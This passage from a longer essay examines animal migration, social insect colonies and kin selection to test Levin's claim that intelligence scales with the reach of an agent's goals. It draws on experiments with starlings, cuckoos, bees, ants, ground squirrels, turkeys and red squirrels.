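Starlings are sociable, so the young birds might just have joined local flocks, and the review *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* interprets the experiment this way. Pot and colleagues checked by tracing starlings that others had ringed in Switzerland. The Swiss birds flew further south and regularly crossed to North Africa, which the displaced young birds did not do. Releasing young birds with an equal number of adults also made no detectable difference to where the young birds went. But Perdeck caught his starlings during migration, and the young ones could already have learned their direction from older birds. The evidence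 that direction is inherited therefore comes mainly from hand-reared warblers and blackcaps.

Corrective reach does not depend on where the direction came from. In an ordinary autumn, flying southwest from The Hague takes a young starling to a place where it can survive the winter, so the behaviour has a functional reach of hundreds of kilometres and several months. After the displacement, the adults adjusted their course to reach a place hundreds of kilometres away, while the young birds kept the same heading as before. An observer who had only watched young and adult starlings arrive in England would think that both were aiming for it.

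The young birds did respond to some aspects of where they were. In *An experiment on the ending of autumn migration in starlings* (1964), Perdeck describes releasing 2,703 young starlings at Barcelona, near the Ebro valley, where starlings winter well. Those he had caught early in the season, when they still had far to go, mostly flew past the valley. Nearly all those he had caught late stopped there, and all 13 of these late birds reported that winter were within 300 kilometres of the release point. In the less suitable countryside of Switzerland, only 6% of the late birds stopped within that distance, compared with 64% of similar birds released in the Netherlands.

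A young starling therefore has a clock that keeps it moving at first, and later a tendency to stop where conditions are good and leave where they are bad. This tendency gets the bird through the winter fairly reliably, although the bird is only responding to the land it has reached.

Experience seems to explain the difference between young and adult birds. In another experiment, Perdeck moved about 3,400 young starlings at the end of winter, and these birds did correct their course towards the breeding area, which they already knew. Kasper Thorup's team found the same contrast between adults and young over a much greater distance when they flew white-crowned sparrows 3,700 kilometres from Washington State to New Jersey and tracked them by radio. Eight adults headed on average west-southwest, towards their usual wintering area, while nine young birds headed roughly south, as they would have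 at home.

### Young birds that correct for a move

The clock-and-compass programme looks too crude to explain migration fully. When caged migrants get plenty of food after a fast, they stop being restless for a while, as they would at a good feeding place on their route. These breaks can take up 25 to 30% of the season, but the season does not lengthen enough to make up for them. If the clock alone determined when a wild bird stopped migrating, a bird that had fed for too long on the way might end up in the middle of the Sahara.

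Some young birds also seem to know when they are in the wrong place. Researchers moved young cuckoos 1,800 kilometres east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia, and tracked them. The birds appeared to find their way back to their species' normal route, although they had never flown it. Young whitethroats, garden warblers and willow warblers also corrected their direction after being moved about 1,100 kilometres from Denmark to the Faroe Islands.

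By contrast, Mouritsen (1999) found in *How do young night migrating passerines use their compasses for orientation* that the simple programme predicted the spread of directions among ringed pied flycatchers well. Species may well differ. Chernetsov and Utvenko suggest that many young birds inherit something between a bare direction and a full map, a set of "beacons" from which they can judge roughly how far along the route they are.

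The Earth's magnetic field could provide such beacons because it varies from place to place. In one experiment, young thrush nightingales in Sweden put on more fat when researchers simulated the magnetic field of northern Egypt, where wild birds must fatten before crossing the Sahara. When the team repeated the experiment, the effect appeared in early August but not two weeks later, when all the birds fattened anyway. Northern wheatears, by contrast, gained less fat when the field simulated progress along their route. Magnetic cues therefore seem to affect young birds on their first migration, but not in the same way in every species.

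A beacon could also let a young bird correct its course from far away without much of a model of the journey. If a cuckoo inherited a tendency to turn west wherever the magnetic field had certain properties, it could get back to its route from Kazan without representing Africa or even the next stage of the journey.

### Which of these animals have distant goals?

If a goal is what a system still pursues after a disturbance, as Levin holds, the experiments divide the animals as follows:

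| Animal | Distant outcome | Disturbance | What the animal did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground squirrel | Surviving the winter, months ahead | Constant light and temperature | Fattened and hibernated anyway |
| 17-year cicada | Coming up with its generation | Trees that blossomed twice a year | Came up a year early |
| Bogong moth | Caves up to 1,000 km away | Rotated night sky | Turned with the sky |
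| Young starling | Usual wintering area | Move of about 600 km | Flew a parallel course and missed it |
| Adult starling | Usual wintering area | Move of about 600 km | Corrected towards it |
| Young cuckoo | Normal migration route | Move of 1,800 km | Apparently returned to it |

Only adult starlings and young cuckoos showed that they had a distant goal. The squirrels, cicadas and moths may have had no way of detecting the disturbance, so their results do not show that they cannot correct for one.

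The starlings are a problem for the claim that intelligence scales with how far an animal's goals extend. An adult's goals extend hundreds of kilometres further than a young bird's, though the two are the same species and have much the same brain. The adult has already spent a winter somewhere and can find the place again. Calling it more intelligent for that reason would make intelligence depend heavily on where an animal happens to have been.

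### Did selection do the planning?

A defender of Levin's claim could reply that these animals only follow local cues, and that their behavior prepares them for the future because natural selection shaped it. A cicada would then have a small cognitive light cone, however long it spends underground, and its modest intelligence would fit the claim.

"Planning" is a loose word for what selection does, since selection has no information about the future. Birds that flew the wrong way in the past left fewer descendants, and the headings that survive will keep working only while winters and coastlines stay roughly as they were. But the reply correctly explains why cicadas and young starlings behave as if they had distant goals. It also fits Levin's own definition, because these animals did not correct for the disturbances.

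The defender has a problem if their reason is that the animals follow local cues. An adult starling in Switzerland can also respond only to what it senses there and what it remembers. The same is true of Brea's simulated jay and Lind's simulated raven. If following local cues rules out a distant goal, it rules one out for both simulated birds, and perhaps for real jays and ravens too. In that case, the ravens would be planning only a few seconds ahead, the time it takes to pick up a stone, instead of 17 hours.

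Associative learning is much like natural selection, since both preserve what has worked without predicting what will work in the future. The main difference is that learning happens within one animal's life. If stones stopped opening the box, a raven could learn to leave them behind. A cicada that emerges in the wrong year does not get another chance, and only its lineage can change, over many generations.

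The defender could therefore credit an animal only for corrections it makes during its own life. This rule would exclude the cicada and keep the adult starling. It would also keep the raven if ravens adjust when a stone fails many hours later, but the tool-saving experiments did not test this.

But the young cuckoo would also pass, since it corrected its course during its own life. The defender might exclude it because it inherited its ability to correct its course. Levin can hardly accept that restriction, because the axolotl also inherits its ability to regrow a limb, and he counts the finished limb as a goal. So if the cuckoos did return to their route, they have a goal that extends well over a thousand kilometres.

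Members of the crow family do well on many problem-solving tests, but when researchers moved 507 hooded crows 750 kilometres west during their spring migration, neither the young crows nor the adults corrected for it. They may have had less reason to, since they could settle and breed where they ended up, so the result doesn't show that they were unable to. The cuckoos' success is harder to reconcile with the claim that more intelligent animals look further ahead, because it is evidence that a bird with no reputation for problem-solving can act towards a very distant goal.

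## Ant and honeybee colonies

A honeybee worker that emerges in June usually dies within about six weeks, long before the winter that her honey will help the colony survive. In a cold climate, a colony eats roughly 20 kilograms of honey or more between autumn and spring. The bees that eat it emerge in late summer and autumn and live for several months, and most of them gathered little or none of it. The foraging of a June worker, who has only about a million neurons, therefore has a functional reach of about half a year, several times her own lifespan.

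The biologist Deborah Gordon has followed colonies of red harvester ants in the Arizona desert since the 1980s. A colony lives for 20 to 30 years, as long as its queen, but each worker lives only about a year. The workers store seeds and maintain a nest that the colony will still use long after they die.

Colonies are the hardest case for the claim that intelligence scales with the reach of an agent's goals. If a colony's goals belong to its workers, then animals with tiny brains have goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes, as Levin and his co-authors say human beings do. Perhaps nobody has the goals, as with the cicadas, and selection has shaped workers whose habits together produce the colony's behavior. Levin prefers a third answer, that the colony is itself an agent with a larger cognitive light cone than any of its members.

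### How a swarm chooses a nest

In late spring, a crowded honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about 10,000 workers, which hang from a branch while a few hundred of them look for a hollow tree. A small hollow can't hold enough honey for the following winter. The biologist Thomas Seeley tested how well swarms choose by taking them to an island with almost no trees and offering each swarm five boxes. One box had a good volume of 40 litres, and the other four had only 15 litres each. Four of the five swarms moved into the large box.

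Seeley and his colleagues worked out most of the process:

1. A scout inspects a hollow, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the swarm. The angle of each waggle run gives the direction of the site, and its duration gives the distance. The better the site, the more runs she makes.
2. Other scouts follow her dance, fly to the site and inspect it themselves. If they find it good enough, they dance for it too.
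3. Each scout keeps revisiting her site, but she dances less after every trip and eventually stops. Suppose a scout makes 90 runs for a good site and 30 for a poor one, and 15 fewer after each trip. The good site gets 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 runs from her, and the poor one gets 30 + 15 = 45. A threefold difference in the first dance has become a sevenfold difference in advertising.
4. Scouts also interrupt dancers that favour other sites, by butting them and giving a short buzz called a stop signal. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a study of foraging honeybees, explains that a single stop signal rarely ends a dance, but that many of them together suppress recruitment.
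5. When 20 to 30 scouts are at one site at the same time, they have reached a quorum. They return to the swarm and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. The swarm then takes off, and the scouts lead it to the new nest.

Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested whether swarms wait for a quorum of scouts at the site or for the dancers to agree. They put five good boxes side by side instead of one. The dancers all advertised the same place, but the scouts there spread out among the boxes, so it took longer for enough of them to gather in any one. The swarms also took longer to start piping and to leave, as expected if scouts respond to a quorum.

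Most scouts visit only one site, so hardly any bee compares the options. The swarm compares them through competition between the scouts' dances. Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012), in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, report Seeley's argument that the workers in a swarm are like the sensory units of a "collective brain". *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* also notes how similar the interactions between neurons in a brain circuit look to those between animals in a group.

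Choosing a large hollow benefits the colony more than half a year later. But a scout only needs to respond to the hollow's present size, and natural selection can explain why she does. The swarm combines many such judgements very well, but the bees don't consider the winter at any step.

### How harvester ants regulate foraging

Harvester ants solve the simpler problem of how many ants to send out. They live in a hot desert, and an ant searching for seeds loses water. *Regulation of harvester ant foraging as a closed-loop excitable system* explains that wind and floods scatter the seeds, so the ants spread out to search instead of laying scent trails to particular places.

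*From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* describes what prompts an ant to leave the nest and forage. An ant waiting inside the nest touches other ants with its antennae and detects the chemicals on their bodies. The more often it meets foragers returning with food, the more likely it is to go out. Foragers normally keep searching until they find a seed, so they come back sooner when seeds are plentiful.

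Suppose 200 ants are out and each takes 20 minutes to find a seed. On average, 10 ants return every minute. If seeds become scarce and each search takes 40 minutes, only 5 return every minute. The waiting ants then meet returning ants half as often, so fewer of them leave. This is how the colony responds to a food shortage without any ant measuring it.

*The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information* describes a mathematical model of this process, in which each returning forager raises the chance that another ant leaves. The model has no central control and no information about where the food is, but it produces numbers of outgoing ants reasonably close to counts from real nests. Other insects use similar signals. According to *Interactions Increase Forager Availability and Activity in Harvester Ants*, returning foragers in some wasps may prompt their nestmates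 to go out by biting them.

### What colonies correct for

Harvester ant colonies adjust their foraging to recent success and current conditions, and the mechanism suggests that they aren't anticipating next month's seed supply. In *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity*, Gordon, Dektar and Pinter-Wollman (2013) changed the rate at which foragers returned in 94 trials with 17 colonies over three years. This changed the rate at which ants left the nest, so the experimenters could mislead a colony about its recent success without changing the amount of food in the desert. The effect was stronger when the air was humid and foragers lost less water.

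The colony makes this correction over minutes or perhaps hours. The response generally makes sense, since a forager's failure to return is usually a sign that food is scarce or that something has gone wrong. But a colony that had a target for its seed stores, and could tell how full they were, would have had some reason to ignore a brief fall in the rate of return.

Honeybee colonies do regulate how much pollen they store. In 1992, Jennifer Fewell and Mark Winston gave some colonies a lot of stored pollen and others very little. The colonies with little pollen collected it about 54% faster than the others, and within 16 days both groups had returned to roughly their original levels. This is a good example of a goal in Levin's sense, because the colony returns to its usual level from either too much pollen or too little. The correction takes up to about two weeks, a large part of a summer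 forager's remaining life.

Storing honey for the winter is different. If a colony has flowers and empty comb, it goes on storing honey long after it has enough to reach spring, which is why beekeepers can take some. A colony aiming for a winter's supply should slow down once it has that much. A large surplus is sensible insurance against a hard winter, so this doesn't prove that colonies can't aim for a particular amount. But the functional reach of half a year isn't evidence that the corrective reach is as long.

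### Is the colony the agent?

This correction happens across the whole colony, not inside any one bee or ant. A forager ant responds to the ants she meets, but the amount that stays near a set level, such as the pollen in a hive's combs, is the colony's total. Gordon and colleagues also found that some colonies consistently forage more than others from year to year. Workers live only about a year, so these differences must belong to the colony in some sense, perhaps through its queen's genes.

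A colony can even keep its memory outside its members. Argentine ants connect their nests with trails of pheromone, a scent that attracts other ants. As Lihoreau and colleagues explain, the scent evaporates, so ants must keep renewing the trails. Roundabout routes take longer to walk, so ants renew them less often and they fade first. The colony ends up with short connections between its nests, though no ant has compared the routes or remembers them.

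So there is a reasonable case for calling a colony an agent with a larger cone than a worker's. The claim about intelligence also requires the colony to be better than a worker at solving problems. That is usually hard to test because a colony and an ant face different problems. For instance, no single ant has to divide foragers between tasks.

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, gave ants and people the same puzzle, both alone and in groups. The solver has to move a large T-shaped load through two narrow slits that divide a rectangular space into three chambers. The load fits through only if the solver turns it in an indirect sequence of moves. Longhorn crazy ants, about 3 millimetres long, tried it alone, in groups of about 7 and in groups of about 80. People tried a larger version alone, in groups of 6 to 9 and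 in groups of 26, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024). The experimenters got the ants to take part by misleading them into treating the load as food to bring home.

Larger groups of ants did better than smaller ones. To make the human groups' conditions more similar to the ants', the researchers told some groups of people not to talk or gesture, and had some wear masks and sunglasses. These groups did worse than people on their own. Groups that could talk did about as well as their average member, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*. People outperformed ants on average, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones.

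Ants do better in large groups because the load keeps moving. In the researchers' model, quoted in Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest, but after about ten seconds it mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. When only a few ants are pulling, each new arrival can change the direction, so the load wobbles. With 80, no single ant has much effect, and the load slides along a wall until it reaches an opening, much as a person might get through a maze by keeping one hand on the wall.

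A related experiment on the same kind of ant shows how much a group's behavior depends on its size alone, since the ants' brains were the same in every group. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) describes a robot that tugged very gently on a load while ants carried it. Without the tugging, groups of two to four ants moved loads erratically, and larger groups moved them in a more orderly way. Groups of intermediate size, between the erratic and the orderly ones, responded most to the robot.

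Dreyer's result supports Levin in one respect, because a collective solved a problem that its members could hardly solve alone. It also fits his argument about local maxima. An ant that only pulls towards the nest gets stuck, like a dog straining at a fence, but the group gets free because it keeps moving in the same direction for a while. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory that no single ant has.

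But the extra ability didn't come from a longer planning horizon. One ant and 80 ants have the same goal, to get the load home, and neither looks ahead to the next slit. The large group would score higher than the single ant on K, Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of search efficiency, but H, the number of steps the group looks ahead, would stay close to zero. A defender could reply that the cone did get larger, because it includes memory as well as anticipation. If so, it grew only by the time a load keeps its direction, which is seconds and is unrelated to the colony's ability to survive for 20 years.

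The results from the silent groups of people suggest that combining intelligent agents can also make the whole less capable. These groups tended to try the most obvious moves first, since those were the easiest to agree on without talking. Levin would probably accept this, because his example of a collective, the sheet of cells, depends on how the cells are connected. But it means the size of a collective is a poor guide to its intelligence.

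Ofer Feinerman, whose laboratory ran the maze experiment, explains in CORDIS's *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness* that ants moving only as a collective would get stuck in dead ends. Individual ants that know the way to the nest then free the group. Whether the agent is the ant or the group may therefore depend on the part of the journey.

### Social life and brain size

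If workers needed intelligence to run a colony, social insects should have larger brains than solitary ones, or at least larger mushroom bodies. These are paired brain structures that combine information from different senses and are involved in learning and memory. In 1850 the French naturalist Félix Dujardin noticed that honeybees have very large mushroom bodies, and biologists long assumed that social life was the reason.

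In *Parasitoidism, not sociality, is associated with the evolution of elaborate mushroom bodies*, Farris and Schulmeister (2010) tested this by comparing species across the group that includes wasps, bees and ants. Lihoreau and colleagues report that the comparison covered 22 species and found large, elaborate mushroom bodies to be as common in solitary species as in social ones. These structures seem to have evolved about 90 million years before social life did, when the ancestors of these insects stopped feeding on plants and became parasitoids, whose larvae feed on another insect and kill it. A parasitoid mother has to find suitable victims and, in some species, remember where her nest is, so foraging probably explains the large mushroom bodies better than social life does.

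Large societies might allow workers to have smaller brains. Wulfila Gronenberg and Andre Riveros predicted that brains would grow with social complexity while colonies are small and members know each other as individuals, then shrink in large colonies where each worker specialises in a few tasks. Evidence from wasps partly supports this. Drexel University's *Do Insect Societies Share Brain Power?* reports that Sean O'Donnell's team compared social and solitary wasps and found that the regions for central processing had become smaller in the social species. O'Donnell's explanation, which he calls distributed cognition, is that a wasp that can rely on its nestmates needs less brain of its own.

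The evidence from ants is less consistent. Riveros and his colleagues found that among fungus-growing ants, species with larger colonies tended to have smaller brains for their body size. But in 2016, Frances Kamhi and colleagues compared weaver ants, which live in very large and complex colonies, with a species of *Formica* whose colonies are simpler. The weaver ants had larger brains, and mushroom bodies made up a larger share of them. Comparing two species reveals little about the cause, as with the tamarins and marmosets, and it seems too early to state a general rule about colony size and brain size in ants.

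In some bees, living with others is associated with larger mushroom bodies, but apparently only in some members of the colony. In *Megalopta genalis*, a bee that can live alone or in small groups, dominant breeding females have much larger mushroom bodies than both their subordinate workers and females that breed alone. Competing for dominance may take more brainpower than cooperating. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* similarly suggests that female orchid bees need large mushroom bodies because they nest alone at some times and in small hierarchies at others.

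Impressive social behaviour can also require very little extra brain. Some *Polistes* wasps recognise each other by their faces, yet the visual parts of their brains are no larger than those of close relatives that don't learn faces. Honeybees have no obvious brain pathway for the waggle dance. So a colony's reach can grow greatly without its workers becoming more intelligent. If the worker is the agent, this counts against the claim that reach tracks intelligence. If the colony is the agent, testing the claim would require comparing many colonies of different species on the same problems, as the T-shaped load allows for crazy ants and people. Nobody has done this on a large scale.

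### Ants that rescue and treat the injured

Workers also make sacrifices to help one another, mostly because their nestmates are relatives that share their genes. Rescue is one of the clearest examples. The helper frees or protects another animal in immediate danger, taking a risk or making some other sacrifice, and gets no direct benefit. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* reports that researchers have found rescue behaviour in 25 ant species.

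Matabele ants of sub-Saharan Africa eat only termites. A few hundred march together to raid a termite feeding site, where termite soldiers fight back. Frank, Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *Saving the injured*, watched ants carry injured nestmates home after these raids, typically about three per raid. Some had lost a leg or antenna, and others had a termite clinging to them. When the researchers forced 60 of these injured ants to walk home alone, 32% died on the way, mostly caught by spiders, compared with 10% of healthy ants on the same journey. Almost none of the ants that were carried died, and 38 of 40 marked ants later went on another raid.

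The helpers respond to two sulphur compounds that an injured ant releases from a gland in its head. When the researchers put the gland's contents on healthy ants, nestmates carried those ants home too. Ants returning from a raid picked up injured nestmates, but ants on their way to a raid ignored them. Injured ants from other colonies were always attacked. In the researchers' model, rescue lets a colony maintain 28.7% more ants, so the colony can benefit greatly without any worker anticipating it.

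Treatment continues in the nest. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* (Frank, Kesner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 90% of ants with soil in their wounds died within 36 hours if kept alone, compared with 22% of those returned to their nestmates. For wounds infected with one dangerous bacterium, the figures were 93% and 8%. The nestmates lick the wound and sometimes apply an antimicrobial secretion from a gland on the thorax. When the researchers plugged this gland in all members of a group, every infected ant died, compared with 33% in groups that could use it.

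The ants also adjust their treatment to the wound. They applied the secretion more often to infected wounds than to clean ones 10 to 12 hours after the injury, when untreated ants start to die. By then the infection had changed the mixture of chemicals on the injured ant's body, which probably lets others detect it. So a nurse responds to an infection as it develops, and her treatment has an effect over the next day or so.

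Florida carpenter ants have lost this gland, and they amputate instead. Frank, Buffat and colleagues (2024), in *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society*, cut ants on one of two leg segments, infected the wounds and put the ants back with their nestmates. When the cut was on the femur, or thigh, nestmates licked the wound and then bit through the leg near its base in 21 of 24 ants. Those 21 survived and the other three died. Nestmates never amputated when the cut was on the tibia, lower down the leg.

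The three deaths are weak evidence, because an ant that dies early can't have its leg removed. The researchers therefore also amputated legs on ants that they kept alone. Amputating an hour after infection greatly improved survival for femur wounds, but for tibia wounds it helped only if they did it immediately. The ants need at least 40 minutes to bite off a leg, so by not amputating for tibia wounds, they avoid an operation that would come too late. Bacteria probably spread faster from the tibia because a cut there damages less of the muscle that circulates an ant's blood.

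A simple response to the position of the wound would produce these choices, even though they look like medical judgement. The carpenter ants amputated legs with clean wounds about as often as legs with infected wounds. So did a related African species, in which amputation more than doubled survival, according to the University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025). Amputation can no longer stop an infection once it shows, so it is best done early, but an ant can amputate early without expecting the wound to become infected. An experimenter could test for a longer corrective reach by making amputations useless for several weeks and seeing whether the ants stopped performing them.

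The wound-care experiments also show that an animal may need only simple abilities to help many others. Ants tell nestmates from strangers by a colony smell, and according to Lihoreau and colleagues, this may take only simple processes such as sensory receptors getting used to that smell. An ant doesn't have to know its nestmates individually, so as its colony grows from a hundred members to a million, the number of ants it would help can grow too, without the ant needing more memory or intelligence.

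## Ground squirrels, turkeys and other animals that help relatives

Belding's ground squirrels live in mountain meadows in the western United States. When a weasel or a coyote approaches, some of them sit up, often on a prominent rock, and call for several minutes. Calling is dangerous. *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls* (Sherman, 1977) reports that predators stalked or chased 13% of callers and only 5% of the squirrels that kept quiet.

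Sherman and his assistants spent three summers watching squirrels in a Sierra Nevada meadow. They could recognise individuals and knew which were related through the female line. They saw predators and marked squirrels together 102 times. At least one squirrel gave an alarm call in 40 of the 47 cases when only females were present, but in only 4 of the 22 cases when only males were. Daughters settle near their mothers and sons move hundreds of metres away, so a female is much more likely than a male to have relatives within earshot.

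Females also differed from one another in how often they called. Breeding females with a living daughter or granddaughter but no other close female relatives called on 18 of 27 occasions, compared with 5 of 24 for breeding females with no known living relatives. Parental care could explain that difference. It is less likely to explain why females with a living mother or sister, but no daughters or granddaughters, called on 13 of 18 occasions, compared with 3 of 17 for females without any of these relatives. But the samples are small, and in another of Sherman's comparisons breeding females with no known living relatives also called often, on 14 of 19 occasions.

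In some species, alarm calls may be little more than parental care. Among yellow-bellied marmots, mothers whose pups had just come above ground called more than any other marmots, and a marmot's relatedness to the rest of its group explained none of the variation in calling.

### Why helping a relative can pay

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection should favour helping others even when it harms the helper. A gene that makes an animal help others will lose copies if the helper has fewer young, but it will gain copies if the animals that benefit are unusually likely to carry the same gene, as relatives are.

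Suppose 10% of a population carry a gene for helping a full brother. An animal that helps has one fewer offspring, and its brother has two more. For simplicity, this example leaves out the genes that the young get from their other parents.

1. The brother has a one in two chance of having inherited the same copy of the gene. If he hasn't, he may still carry it by chance, like anyone else, with a probability of 10%. His total probability of carrying it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
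2. His two extra offspring therefore add 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 copies of the gene on average.
3. The helper certainly carries the gene, so the offspring it gives up removes 1 copy.
4. Overall, the population has gained one offspring and 0.1 copies. This is 10%, the same as the gene's existing share, so the gene neither spreads nor declines.

If the brother has three more offspring instead of two, the population gains two offspring and 0.65 copies. That is 32.5%, so the gene spreads. For a gene with any share p, a recipient with relatedness r, a benefit b and a cost c, the copies gained beyond the existing share are

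b[r + (1 − r)p] − c − p(b − c) = (1 − p)(rb − c)

This is positive whenever rb is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule. Relatedness is a half for full brothers, a quarter for half-brothers and an eighth for first cousins. Asked whether he would die to save his brother, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane replied that he would do it for two brothers or eight cousins, the break-even numbers.

### Turkeys that court for a brother

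Some male wild turkeys court females together, but only the dominant male mates. Krakauer (2005), in *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, estimated all three quantities in the rule for birds in California, using blood samples to establish relatedness and paternity. The partners' average relatedness was 0.42. A dominant male with a partner fathered about 6.1 more young than a male courting alone, and a subordinate gave up about 0.9 young, which is what he could have expected on his own. So

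rb − c = 0.42 × 6.1 − 0.9 ≈ 1.7

With these figures, helping pays if relatedness is above 0.9/6.1, or about 0.15. A turkey should therefore help a half-brother but not a cousin.

The genetic measurements mattered because a well-known earlier study of turkeys in Texas had none. In *Kin Selection in Rio Grande Turkeys*, Balph, Innis and Balph pointed out that nobody knew how closely the partners in that study were related. They calculated that groups of the reported number and size were very unlikely to consist only of brothers.

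Krakauer's estimate of the benefit is less certain than his estimate of relatedness, because males with partners may also be better at attracting females. If so, some of the 6.1 extra young would have been born without any help. But selection would still favor helping as long as the benefit was more than about 2.1 young, just over a third of the estimate.

Males that court females together aren't always relatives. In lance-tailed manakins, small tropical birds, the subordinate male rarely fathers chicks and is unrelated to the male he helps, according to *Adaptive advantages of cooperative courtship for subordinate male lance-tailed manakins* (2007). He benefits later, through his own reproduction.

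### Squirrels that adopt orphans

North American red squirrels, a different species from the ones Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised without nuts, live alone and defend territories all year. Researchers in the Yukon recorded 54,785 behaviours. Apart from mating and contact within families, only 307 were physical interactions between adults, and all of those were aggressive chases. Yet *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports five cases, in 19 years and 2,230 litters, of a mother raising another female's pup. One pup was only about six days old, so the adoptive mother had probably carried it to her nest.

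All five mothers were related to the pup they adopted. Each orphan had two to four nursing females nearby, only one of them a relative, so if adoption were random, the chance that relatives would adopt all five was about 1%. In another 29 litters, the mother died and a nursing female was available, but none adopted the young. Only two of these litters had a nursing relative nearby.

Adopting a pup harms a mother's own young because pups survive less well in larger litters. The figures imply that each additional littermate lowers a pup's chance of surviving to the next spring by about 3.5 percentage points. A mother's relatedness to her own young is 0.5, so for a mother with four pups the loss was 4 × 0.035 × 0.5, or about 0.070. The orphan had about a 21% chance of surviving in her nest, and its relatedness to her was 0.368, so rb, the benefit weighted by relatedness, was about 0.078. This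 was slightly more than the loss, so adopting the orphan was just worthwhile.

| Mother's own pups | Relatedness to orphan | rb − c | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 0.25 | 0.0882 | Yes |
| 0 | at least 0.125 | 0.0441 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.0079 | Yes |
| 2 (two cases) | at least 0.125 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 3 (two cases) | at least 0.125 | −0.0217 | No |

Gorrell and colleagues call this a particularly clear test of Hamilton's rule. The preference for relatives is clear, but it matches the rule less exactly than it appears to. Two of the adoptions were almost exactly at the threshold where the rule starts to favor adoption. Most of the relatedness figures are minimums, because the researchers could trace only the mothers' side of the family. If the two females that did not adopt were related to the orphans by a quarter instead of an eighth, the rule would have favored adoption for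 them too. The two mothers that had lost their own litters would have gained more by adopting two orphans, which were probably available, but each adopted one.

### The dispute over the rule

In 2010 the biologists Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson attacked kin selection, the theory that traits can evolve through their effects on relatives. Their most contentious claim, according to *Hamilton's rule and its discontents*, was that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". More than 130 biologists replied in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011) that the critics' arguments were "based on a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory" (quoted in Birch and Okasha, 2015).

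Much of the dispute depends on what b and c mean. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, explain that Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up. Often they don't, and then this version of the rule can give the wrong answer. For example, if one guard at a nest saves two young and a second guard saves no more, the benefit of guarding depends on what the other animals do, so no single value of b is correct.

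Theorists can make the rule exact by defining b and c as regression coefficients, which are roughly the slopes of the best-fit straight lines through the whole population's data. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the rule then holds for any trait under natural selection, even one that doesn't involve relatives. But b and c may no longer be the effects of helping. Using a simple model, Okasha and Martens calculated the value of c that an experimenter would find by changing an animal's behaviour, and it differed from the regression value.

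So one version of the rule makes predictions that can fail, while the other is always true but predicts much less, rather like the two readings of Levin's claim. *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role* (Nonacs, 2019) observed that neither side seemed much convinced by the other. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) proposes a family of nested rules, one for each way that an animal's success can depend on its own behaviour and that of others. It is too early to know whether this will settle the matter.

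Field tests are more useful for judging whether the simpler version is a good approximation. Bourke (2014), in *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*, found 12 studies that had estimated all three quantities in the wild. In ten of them, helpers had fewer young because they helped. The rule held in five of these ten, and in three more it held in some years or group sizes. In one study of wasps, helping made no difference either way, and in one study of bees, the workers lost more than they gained. The researchers who studied the bees suggested that the queens manipulated the workers into helping.

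This is a fairly good record, although Bourke acknowledges that the tests assume all costs and benefits have been counted and, generally, that they combine by simple addition. Birds provide broader support. *Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* (Green, Freckleton and Hatchwell, 2016) compared 36 species and found that helpers did more of the work of raising chicks in species where helpers and chicks were more closely related. Within a species, however, relatedness explains only about 10% of the variation in help on average, according to *Direct benefits explain interspecific variation in helping behaviour among cooperatively breeding birds*. Kin selection therefore seems to be an important reason for helping, but far from the only one.

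### How animals recognise relatives

An animal can't observe how many genes it shares with another, so it has to rely on a cue that usually indicates kinship. The simplest cue is location, because a mother that feeds whatever pups are in her nest will nearly always be feeding her own. When experimenters moved young red squirrels between nests, the foster pups grew as fast as the mother's own, which suggests she treated them alike.

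Gorrell and colleagues therefore suggest that an adoptive mother recognises the orphan's mother, while that mother is still alive, rather than the orphan itself. She might recognise this neighbour by her territorial call, or rattle, but the evidence is mixed. Shonfield (2017) found that squirrels did not distinguish the unprompted rattles of relatives from those of non-relatives, and concluded that recognition may depend on context.

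Female Belding's ground squirrels can tell full sisters from half-sisters by smell, as Pfennig and Sherman (1995) report in *Kin Recognition*. Females mate with about two males on average, so full sisters and half-sisters can grow up in the same nest. Sharing a nest therefore can't explain how the squirrels tell them apart.

Squirrels may tell full sisters from half-sisters by comparing another squirrel's smell with their own, which biologists call self-referent matching. If genes affect odour, a full sister should smell more like the squirrel than a half-sister does. Experimenters tested the idea with golden hamsters that had lived only with non-relatives since birth. The hamsters still responded differently to the odours of relatives and non-relatives they had never met, which suggests that they used their own smell for comparison.

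These abilities don't require a large brain or a complicated social life. Grey mouse lemurs are small-brained primates that forage alone. *Paternal kin recognition in the high frequency / ultrasonic range* (Kessler, Scheumann and colleagues, 2012) reports that females paid more attention to recorded courtship calls from unrelated males than to those from their fathers, even when familiarity could not explain the difference. Some tiger salamander larvae are cannibals, but they avoid eating their relatives.

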